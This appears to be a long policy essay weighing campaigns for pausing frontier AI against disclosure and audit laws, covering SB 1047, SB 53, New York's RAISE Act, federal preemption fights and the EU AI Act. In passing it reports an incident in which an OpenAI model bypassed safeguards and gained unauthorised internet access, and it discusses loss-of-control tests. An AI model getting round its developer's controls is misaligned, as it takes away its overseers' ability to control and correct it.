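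A more serious objection is that the details decide whether a pause works at all. *We're Not Ready* warns that campaigning for a pause now could produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Or governments might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms, refining existing models and accumulating chips. Once such a pause ended or companies found a way round it, progress could be much faster, and the international race fiercer, than if nobody had paused. Another commenter under Soares's essay, who puts the risk nearer 25% than 90%, gives the example of Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah's regime to end and were right about it, but had little control over what replaced it.

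Elmore personally thinks that even a pause by one country would be safer than none. She argues that if the United States stopped, its competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to make the same discoveries. MIRI shares her urgency but has already drafted its treaty, so a group can call for an immediate halt without leaving the details until later.

### Time and money

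MIRI warns that "the clock is ticking", and Miotti writes that the window for action is narrow and closing. If superintelligence may arrive within a few years, legislators may not have time to pass the second or third law in a gradual sequence. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* gives an example of how slow even modest steps can be. Experts have long wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions the idea, but screening is still not compulsory. The example shows that gradual regulation may be too slow, but it gives no reason to think that a global ban, which would be far more costly and controversial, could pass any faster.

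Modest measures take more resources from a campaign for a halt when a group lobbies for them than when it only endorses them. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not competing with any stronger bill, so an organisation that spent most of its time on strong measures could endorse them and, at worst, puzzle a few supporters who thought it wanted a global halt. But a lobbyist who spends a year on a transparency law cannot spend that year on a treaty. The essay welcomes other people's campaigns for weak laws but favours putting any extra effort into strong ones, though it admits that the arguments for this are "far from definitive".

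Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, thinks the AI safety community has already wasted much of its effort. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk, but that think tanks assume policymakers are hard to persuade and so worry about seeming respectable. He says this outlook has kept diverting resources from honest approaches like his own, and he credits ControlAI's campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium.

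A critic who commented on Alfour's essay was unimpressed that ControlAI's campaign had gathered signatures from members of Parliament and briefed more than 150 British representatives. He wanted many of those politicians to make an AI takeover one of their core issues. The debates and signatures show that blunt talk about extinction can get a hearing in Parliament, but not that ControlAI would have achieved less by spending the same money on a modest bill.

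## Views from outside the movement: regulate without pausing, or do neither

Many people who want governments to regulate frontier AI think demanding a pause is a mistake. Some would campaign only for audits and reporting requirements. Others would accept a pause, but only later or only if tests show that a model is dangerous. Still other critics want neither a pause nor most of the rules.

### Rules in place of a pause

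Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, takes English opponents of housebuilding as a model for AI campaigners. The most effective of them say they are protecting the countryside, a goal few people oppose. In the 1940s, the Campaign to Protect Rural England helped shape a planning system under which officials permit building only when it is in the public interest. Clare says they seldom give permission, and often attach onerous conditions when they do. He suggests that AI campaigners ask for an equivalent system, in which companies would have to prove a model safe before releasing it, with independent safety audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for workers whom AI displaces.

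Clare thinks his proposal would win support more easily than a pause and come closer to the safe progress that worried people want. But he writes that nobody knows how to mitigate the gravest risks. If so, no company could prove its most advanced models safe, and the rule would work as a pause, as one reader pointed out. Clare insists that his proposal is "not about pausing AI", but a suspicious opponent could read the essay as advice on how to get a pause without asking for one.

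Other readers doubted the comparison. Housebuilders are much weaker than AI companies, and no government fears that a rival country will build more houses. Campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops openly opposed the technology itself, and they had successes too.

Another reader replied with survey results showing that about twice as many members of the public supported a pause on AI research as opposed it (51% to 25%). Regulating AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs was more popular, with 70% in favor and 21% against. Support for a pause might fall once people saw the economic effects. A commenter under *We're Not Ready* argues that a pause of more than ten years would also have to stop improvements in chips, which would in effect dismantle companies like Nvidia and cause heavy job losses and a fall in the stock market.

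### Whether the demand discredits modest bills

In 2025, people worried about AI discussed why so few of them endorsed PauseAI. Some objected to details, such as requiring approval for models with one billion parameters. One critic claimed to be able to train a model that size personally. Others thought PauseAI had collected every complaint about AI in one list. A supporter of PauseAI US admitted feeling silly about it, because protesting seemed low-status compared with writing policy reports.

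The broader political objection was that calling for a pause makes a lobbyist easier to attack when she supports smaller measures. If she later backs a transparency bill, its opponents can quote her call for a pause, even if she said she was willing to negotiate, and claim that she wants to destroy America's technological lead or bomb data centres. They would find it much harder to attack her if she had only ever asked for basic reporting. The person who made this argument also admitted that opponents of California's SB 1047 told plenty of lies about the bill, which contained no pause. Staying quiet about a pause may therefore offer less protection than the argument assumes.

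The main reply was that advocates lose little by saying a pause is the best policy, especially if they admit that it isn't yet politically possible. If everyone disowns the idea, transparency becomes the most ambitious proposal in the debate and starts to look extreme. One of Clare's readers cited Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and, in the reader's view, helped bring the milder 2050 target into the mainstream. The example doesn't show that the protests caused the change. Experiments can test the effect of radical demands more directly.

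Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* responds to a 2026 bill from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would place a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht doubts that this radical demand can help, arguing that radicals help moderates only when the moderates want a gentler version of the same thing. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman instead rejected the whole premise within hours, and Leicht reports that they called it "idiocy" and "China First". He expects other legislators to condemn the pause too, because doing so is an easy way to show that their own AI bills are not anti-technology.

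That last prediction may help the pause groups more than Leicht intends. If a senator can pass an audit law by contrasting it with a moratorium, the proposal for a moratorium has made the law easier to pass. Groups that also back intermediate measures would then get something they asked for, though those that want only a halt would gain little.

Leicht also worries about who would write the terms of a pause if one passed. It would need votes from people concerned about jobs, energy or the power of technology companies, who have larger lobbies than people concerned about extinction. With an election approaching, politicians would take the domestic moratorium and put off the treaty, and development would then restart in other countries. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that it is hard to imagine campaigners who are strong enough to popularise a pause but have no say in its terms. A reader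 added that the data-centre bill already contained export controls. Leicht answered that campaigners could easily be strong enough to damage their own cause but too weak to steer a much larger movement.

Leicht's alternative has three stages. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They would then build a supervised market of independent auditors, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what would happen if the auditors' findings convinced everyone that only a global pause would make the risk acceptable. Leicht's plan leaves the final stage open, so it doesn't require anyone to have drafted a treaty or worked out how to verify one by then.

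### Saving a pause for later

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, thinks a pause would be most useful near the point where AI systems can do AI research. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he explained why he did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Once AI speeds up its own development, he said, dangerous abilities could arrive within months. Having two years rather than two months to make those systems safe could then make an enormous difference, while the same delay today would achieve much less. Politicians would also have clearer evidence by then. An early pause might use up their willingness to act. And if only the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain ground.

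Shulman suspects that an early pause would do harm, but he says he would give it low priority even if it did some good, because it would antagonise people who do not share the fears behind it and add little safety. He would rather ask for government supervision of AI companies and reports on large training runs, because these leave a later pause possible. Some pause groups support intermediate measures for much the same reason.

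Shulman might think differently about a binding agreement among the great powers. He most opposes a pause by the United States alone, which he compared in an exchange with Elmore to NATO destroying its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. Another participant suggested that China might take more care once it had the lead, or stop hurrying because its rival had stopped. Shulman thought both unlikely. He also said campaigners should be wary of any intermediate goal that would make things much worse if a treaty never came and only slightly raise the chance of getting one. A national moratorium might fail this test, while a disclosure law easily passes it.

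Elmore expects a pause to become more popular as people get used to hearing about it, and she rejects the idea that political support is a fixed supply to be saved. She says that anyone who wants a pause, at any date, must start asking for it now. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, agrees that waiting would make a pause harder to achieve. Da Rui and Fournes also agree, and expect governments to lose leverage over time.

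Supporters of an early pause say it would make the next one easier because governments learn by doing. A sceptic replied that during COVID-19, frightened people accepted the first lockdowns but came to dislike later ones, so a country may be less willing to act the second time. The comparison is rough, though, because lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while a ban on training new models would leave most people's routines alone.

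Shulman's plan also depends on speed. Arms control talks between two countries can take three or four years once they have begun, far longer than the few months he thinks might matter. Governments that wanted to stop at the critical moment would have to negotiate the stop well in advance, including what would trigger it.

### How a conditional pause would work

A conditional pause is one way of agreeing in advance. A version from the 2023 debate over a moratorium would work roughly as follows:

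1. Regulators choose a dangerous ability to test for, such as whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help.
2. They set a limit, with a margin for error. The model might reach it by completing 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.
3. A developer trains a model, and evaluators test it.
4. If the model reaches the limit, the developer stops making its systems more capable.
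5. The developer resumes once it has produced enough evidence that the risk will not arise.

Supporters say that researchers would learn more this way, because they could study stronger models before the pause. They also worry less about an overhang, the burst of progress that could follow a partial pause. The 2023 proposal assumes that progress will be slower by the time a pause begins, but Shulman expects it to be faster. If he is right, a model could go from comfortably passing its tests to being dangerous very quickly, and regulators would need a much wider safety margin.

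Holden Karnofsky supports conditional pauses as a compromise. In *We're Not Ready*, he puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers soon build AI capable of this, and says that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now. He argues that people who think the danger is small or distant can still agree to stop if a test proves them wrong, and can add other reasons for pausing once they have accepted one. He was then promoting responsible scaling policies, in which companies set such conditions for themselves, but said these would not be enough without stricter regulation. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

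Karnofsky is closer to the pause groups than his preference suggests. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those used for the best current models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no international agreement. He thought an executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either opinion.

A conditional pause leaves the most contentious decisions to whoever writes the rules. They must decide who runs the tests, how much evidence is enough to resume, whether other developers have to stop too, and whether a paused company may improve its existing models or use them internally. Readers of *We're Not Ready* argued over Anthropic's policy at the time because of such questions. One defended it by quoting the company's promise to pause if it lacked certain safeguards, while another found only one clearly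 specified condition and nothing about when a pause would end.

The 2023 proposal also opposed mass campaigning for any pause, because companies under public pressure might choose safety work for how it looks rather than how well it works. Legislators might also restrict a training method that voters dislike and so push developers towards a more dangerous one. But even a conditional pause needs legislators' votes, and da Rui and Fournes would ask where those votes will come from if no voters are demanding action.

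### The companies slow down

Clare, Karnofsky and Shulman made these arguments before the events of 2026, so their essays and interviews do not assess what the companies have done since. In June, Anthropic asked AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's action resembled a conditional pause, except that the company itself decided what counted as a danger sign and when to resume.

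On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also not use a model that advances the frontier for research into more capable successors for 14 days after training it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continues during the delay.

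Amodei also proposed writing a conditional pause into law. The longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes two options he proposed for slowing development of the most powerful models. One would cap the computing power companies use to improve capabilities. The other, which he prefers, would forbid companies to train or deploy models above a capability level chosen by a regulator unless they have matching safeguards in place. He also wants an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one.

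OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed that companies prove their safeguards before moving up each level of capability, but they did not say what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Companies may also be unable to agree on a slowdown, because a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

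These events support part of Shulman's argument, because the companies became more willing to slow down as AI systems came closer to doing AI research. They fit less well with the claim that asking for a slowdown makes a person easy to dismiss, although the head of a large AI company can say things that would destroy a small campaign group's credibility. They also weaken Leicht's claim that the pause has no moderate counterpart, because Amodei's proposal looks very much like one. There is no evidence, however, that pause groups brought that proposal about.

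### The case against both

Critics who reject a halt and most regulation often start by questioning the evidence of danger. One reader of *We're Not Ready* compares the fear of advanced AI to a prediction that an asteroid will wipe out humanity within 12 months. The reader says that anyone predicting the asteroid would have to produce telescope data, while AI scenarios rest on a series of assumptions. OpenAI's September incident makes part of the fear less speculative because it shows that a model can get round its developer's controls, though doing so is still far from causing human extinction.

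People who doubt that extinction is likely can still accept a long pause. One of Clare's readers agreed with the philosopher David Thorstad that people greatly exaggerate extinction risks, and concluded that a very long pause would be acceptable without an emergency that only AI could solve.

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, from the 2023 debate, is more optimistic about safety research. It describes promising ways of using AI models to criticise other models' answers and to generate training data free of dangerous content. Critics of such work say it also makes models more capable. Belrose agrees, and argues that safety and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so halting one might halt the other. This is an argument against a halt and against licences that block training, but it has little force against a duty to report incidents.

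Critics also complain that regulation protects large companies from competition. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suit it, according to UA.News. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June appeal. But AI is now a very public issue, and the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power as an issue becomes politically important.

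Whether a rule would keep out competitors depends mostly on which companies it covers, so timing and motive cannot settle the question. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the regulator to decide where that begins. With a low threshold, a start-up would need lawyers and auditors before it had any revenue, while a high threshold might never affect it.

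The fear of losing to China is a stronger objection to a halt by one country than to an international one. Leicht, who wants regulation, argues that AI has developed in unusually good conditions: democracies control most of the supply chain, several private companies compete, and progress depends on data centres too large to hide. A pause could end these conditions and let development restart under worse control. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that a pause would buy time to improve the situation, and that nobody wins a race that ends in extinction. Leicht conceded in reply that he had not fully developed the argument, but he still expected investors to pull back and other developers to look for methods that a pause could not reach.

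Others fear that if private companies stopped, secret military research would become the most advanced within about three years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, though his company would lose chip orders if it did. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China, in turn, called the American companies' plan a "Cold War tactic". Disclosure rules hardly affect the rivalry between the US and China, since they don't restrict training.

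The last objection is that strict regulation amounts to a halt and would do the same harm to liberty and progress. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause without an end date would eventually require something like a global police state, since better chips and algorithms would let ever smaller groups build dangerous systems. Governments could avoid some of that surveillance by also stopping work on chips and algorithms, but they would then ban far more than large training runs. According to Leicht, Dean Ball thinks that even a pause by the United States alone would have unacceptable consequences for Americans' rights.

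Clare's essay gives these critics some grounds for suspicion. Their objection is fair against a licence like PauseAI's, which would in effect be a halt, but it does not apply to reporting duties. Whether it applies to Amodei's proposal depends on which safeguards the regulator accepts as sufficient.

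## State frontier-AI laws

American states have adopted the country's first laws aimed at frontier models, and their record is a test of whether disclosure rules grow into limits on development. California's legislature first passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California and New York then settled for disclosure rules, and Illinois added compulsory audits in 2026. The White House and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from making such rules.

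### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Wiener estimated that the largest existing models had used about a tenth of that computing power, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as of June 2024. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and build the ability to shut everything down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer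 could not have released the model or used it commercially. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the finished model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, an exemption the committee hoped would reassure open-weight developers. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off a training run. MIRI wants a similar off-switch, but an international one rather than one held by companies.

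California's attorney general could also have asked a court to order a shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Fines under the final bill could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offences, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Because every covered model cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first offence would have exceeded $10 million.

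An earlier draft also barred developers from starting to train a covered model while there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or someone using it, would cause catastrophic harm. This clause would have worked as a conditional pause on training, with the developer making the first judgment about the risk. The June amendments deleted it but kept the ban on release.

Trade associations objected to a related provision under which developers would consider, before training, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. They called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a developer who could not rule out dangerous capabilities could still train the model, with extra protections. Elmore also says that a model cannot be tested before it exists, but concludes that developers should not build it.

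In his veto message, Newsom wrote that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Critics of weak laws also worry about false reassurance, but Newsom raised the concern about a strong law. A year later he signed a law that also exempts smaller models, so this objection cannot fully explain the veto.

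### How SB 53 lost its audits

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. The new bill kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold and placed the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

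All developers above the computing threshold must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report them. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot stop the developer from releasing a model.

An earlier version of the bill was stronger. The committee's analysis lists the changes that lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents, including these:

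| Provision | Earlier version | Version of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
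| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 and the committee had approved an earlier version 10–0, so Wiener was probably more worried about another veto than about too few votes. Even after the concessions, several trade associations complained that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

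Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model now counts only if it leads to death or injury. If nobody was hurt, an incident like OpenAI's in September 2026 would be reportable under SB 53 only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Legislators may therefore never hear of a near miss that might have alarmed them enough to pass a stricter law.

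The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 that matters most for future tightening is who can update the definitions. Under SB 1047, a new state body would have reset the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so legislators must pass another bill to make them. The EU's AI Office can revise its threshold itself.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that the bill would stop competition from pushing developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. It does so only in part. A developer must follow its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state therefore cannot prevent a developer from lowering its standards, though the public can see when one does.

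### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The bill required developers to have a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow SB 53 more closely. They kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but dropped the ban on risky releases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

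| Law | Covers | Maximum penalty | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Yes, through a court, after harm or under imminent threat |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No |
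| RAISE Act as passed | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes, by enforcing the ban on risky releases |
| RAISE Act as signed | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

In both states, the legislature passed a bill that banned dangerous releases and the governor refused to accept it. This counts against the prediction that legislators will be satisfied with a modest law, since these legislators had already voted for a stricter one. A campaign for stricter state laws therefore has to persuade governors too. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so California's next attempt will go to a different governor.

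### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill covers the largest models and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits California dropped from SB 53 would have started two years later, and those in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have started the same year. The Illinois requirement goes beyond the other two states' laws, but California's legislature had already tried to pass one like it.

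Audits address ARI's complaint that nobody systematically checks compliance with SB 53. But if auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a lax framework can pass easily. Unlike a licence requirement, an annual audit requirement also allows a company to release a model without waiting for the next audit.

Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, continue this turn towards outside checks. The early 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813, as drafted, would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies in return for a defence in some lawsuits, but developers could have released models without it. Those drafts would have made auditing more credible, but neither would have let California block a release, and SB 813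 might have weakened liability.

Utah may follow Illinois. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols and incident reports, and he says Utah's lawmakers are considering mandatory audits. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that they are also discussing how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, says lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit would measure.

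State legislators can also undo an AI law after passing it. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that was not aimed at frontier models, and in May 2026 it replaced that law with one based on notices. xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original, but no court had yet ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC, a privacy group, as saying that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

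So far, disclosure has led to more checking of what companies disclose, but not to limits on what they may train. The record is short, and there has been little chance to see whether incident reports lead to stricter laws. California's first public summary of incidents is due by January 2027, so Illinois's legislators voted for audits without seeing it. The summary may not alarm anyone, because SB 53 requires the state to combine the reports and leave out names. The Department of Technology's first recommendations, due by the same date, will show whether California's officials want the law to cover more models.

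### Which pause groups registered support

California's legislative committees publish bill analyses that list the organisations that have taken a position. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 lists FLI as a supporter, as does the Assembly's analysis of SB 53. PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI, ControlAI and MIRI appear in neither, nor in the Assembly's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047. None of the three analyses lists a pause group as an opponent, and the registered opponents are mostly trade associations.

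FLI is also missing from the June 2024 list, but this does not show that it had changed its position, because each list records the positions registered with one committee at one time. The SB 53 analysis notes that some groups may not have updated their positions to reflect recent amendments. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has proposed a treaty based on a conditional pause, is also listed as a supporter of SB 53.

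The public letter to Newsom supporting SB 53, which Encode (2025) published on 24 September, also has no pause group among its 23 signatories. FLI did not sign, although it backed the bill in the Assembly. Most of the signatories work on children's safety, privacy or social media, and they argue for the bill by comparing AI companies with social media companies. A group's absence may therefore mean only that the organisers built their coalition around a different concern.

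FLI supported SB 1047 but asked for a stricter bill. It wanted to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, which it considered too high and hard to assess in testing. It also wanted property damage from biological and similar weapons to count. SB 53 counts such damage, but its threshold for all these harms is more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. FLI still supported SB 53, so at least one group that wants a halt will back a disclosure law weaker than the bill it had tried to strengthen.

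These lists cover only two California bills, and an organisation can help a bill without registering. PauseAI US, for example, campaigns for state safeguards in general, but that is not an endorsement of SB 53.

### Washington tries to overrule the states

The first federal attempt to block state AI laws was Section 43201(c) of the 2025 budget bill, which would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation without replacing state safety rules with federal ones. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 (Hung, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, 2026) by a vote of 99 to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

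Supporters of preemption then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped that too. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

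The White House can still pressure state legislators. Fiefia's first Utah bill used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and required safety plans and incident reports. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The bill does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, since he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary that June with 69.5% of the vote.

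In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have paired a three-year preemption of certain state AI laws with transparency requirements for the largest developers. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

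People disagreed about how much state law the draft would override. The Washington Examiner reported that it would leave recent state laws in place, including the one in Illinois. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing it and warned that technology companies would use the provision in court to get state measures struck down.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The word "new" suggests that existing duties might survive but states could not add to them. That would be a serious loss for people who see disclosure as a first step.

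The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

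By early December, she had not released the full text. The Democratic majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto on their own. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some movement but was unsure how comprehensive any law would be.

### How far opposition to preemption united people

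PauseAI US defended states' right to pass AI laws when its supporters called their representatives about preemption, although those laws would not themselves stop frontier development. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation would have gone the same way without any one group's calls, and others also claim a part in it. For example, Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* mentions appeals by state lawmakers before the vote.

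People who disagreed about SB 53 could easily agree to oppose the 2025 moratorium. Those who thought the law useful wanted to keep it, and those who thought it too weak wanted states to be free to pass a stronger one. ARI considers SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, but it also publicised the state lawmakers' letter opposing the moratorium (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the moratorium too, although his company would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

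The Great American AI Act tested this agreement because it offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he thinks its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written, and he wants Congress to fix it. Demand Progress' coalition letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) urges Congress to reject the bill, arguing that legislators could pass the worthwhile parts separately and should not have to accept a ban on state regulation to get them. The two would respond differently to a version with narrower preemption.

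The allies also want to protect different laws. Fiefia would have states keep regulating children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Pause groups care about state laws mainly because of those catastrophic risks. A federal bill that took over frontier safety and left the rest to the states might satisfy much of the coalition while ending the states' role in regulating the risks that matter most to pause groups.

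Pause groups have their own reason to want a federal law. Congress could stop training nationwide, as the Sanders and Casar bill proposes, but no state can stop it beyond its own borders. A group that wants a national halt could therefore accept preemption of state laws in a federal law that imposed a halt, or perhaps in one that created a strong licensing agency. It would have little reason to accept preemption in exchange for disclosure requirements that three states have already adopted.

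Trahan's floor would avoid that trade, since states could still go further. But it is not always obvious which state laws count as "more protective". One state might require audits but allow 15 days to report an incident, while the federal law required no audits but set a 72-hour deadline. If courts had to decide, developers could challenge each new state law as weaker in some respect, and states might wait years to find out whether their rules were valid.

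## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The governors of California and New York refused to sign bans on risky releases, but the EU AI Act already gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a comparable power. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model removed from the market. Lawmakers wrote the Act to manage the risks of AI, not to slow its development. Whether officials could use it for both purposes depends mainly on who decides that a risk is too high and how firmly the Commission enforces the rules.

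### Two tiers of duties

The Act regulates "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document certain information for the authorities or for businesses that build on its model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

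Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have further duties. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts lists these as model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission says these providers must address loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

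A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more computing power than the Act's threshold is presumed to qualify. Its provider must notify the Commission but can argue that the model should not count. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

A group of independent experts led the drafting of the safety rules in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote those rules for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to update it or find other ways to cover only the most advanced models. This complicates the hope that officials will tighten the threshold over time,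 because the experts who led the drafting want officials to use that power to cover fewer models.

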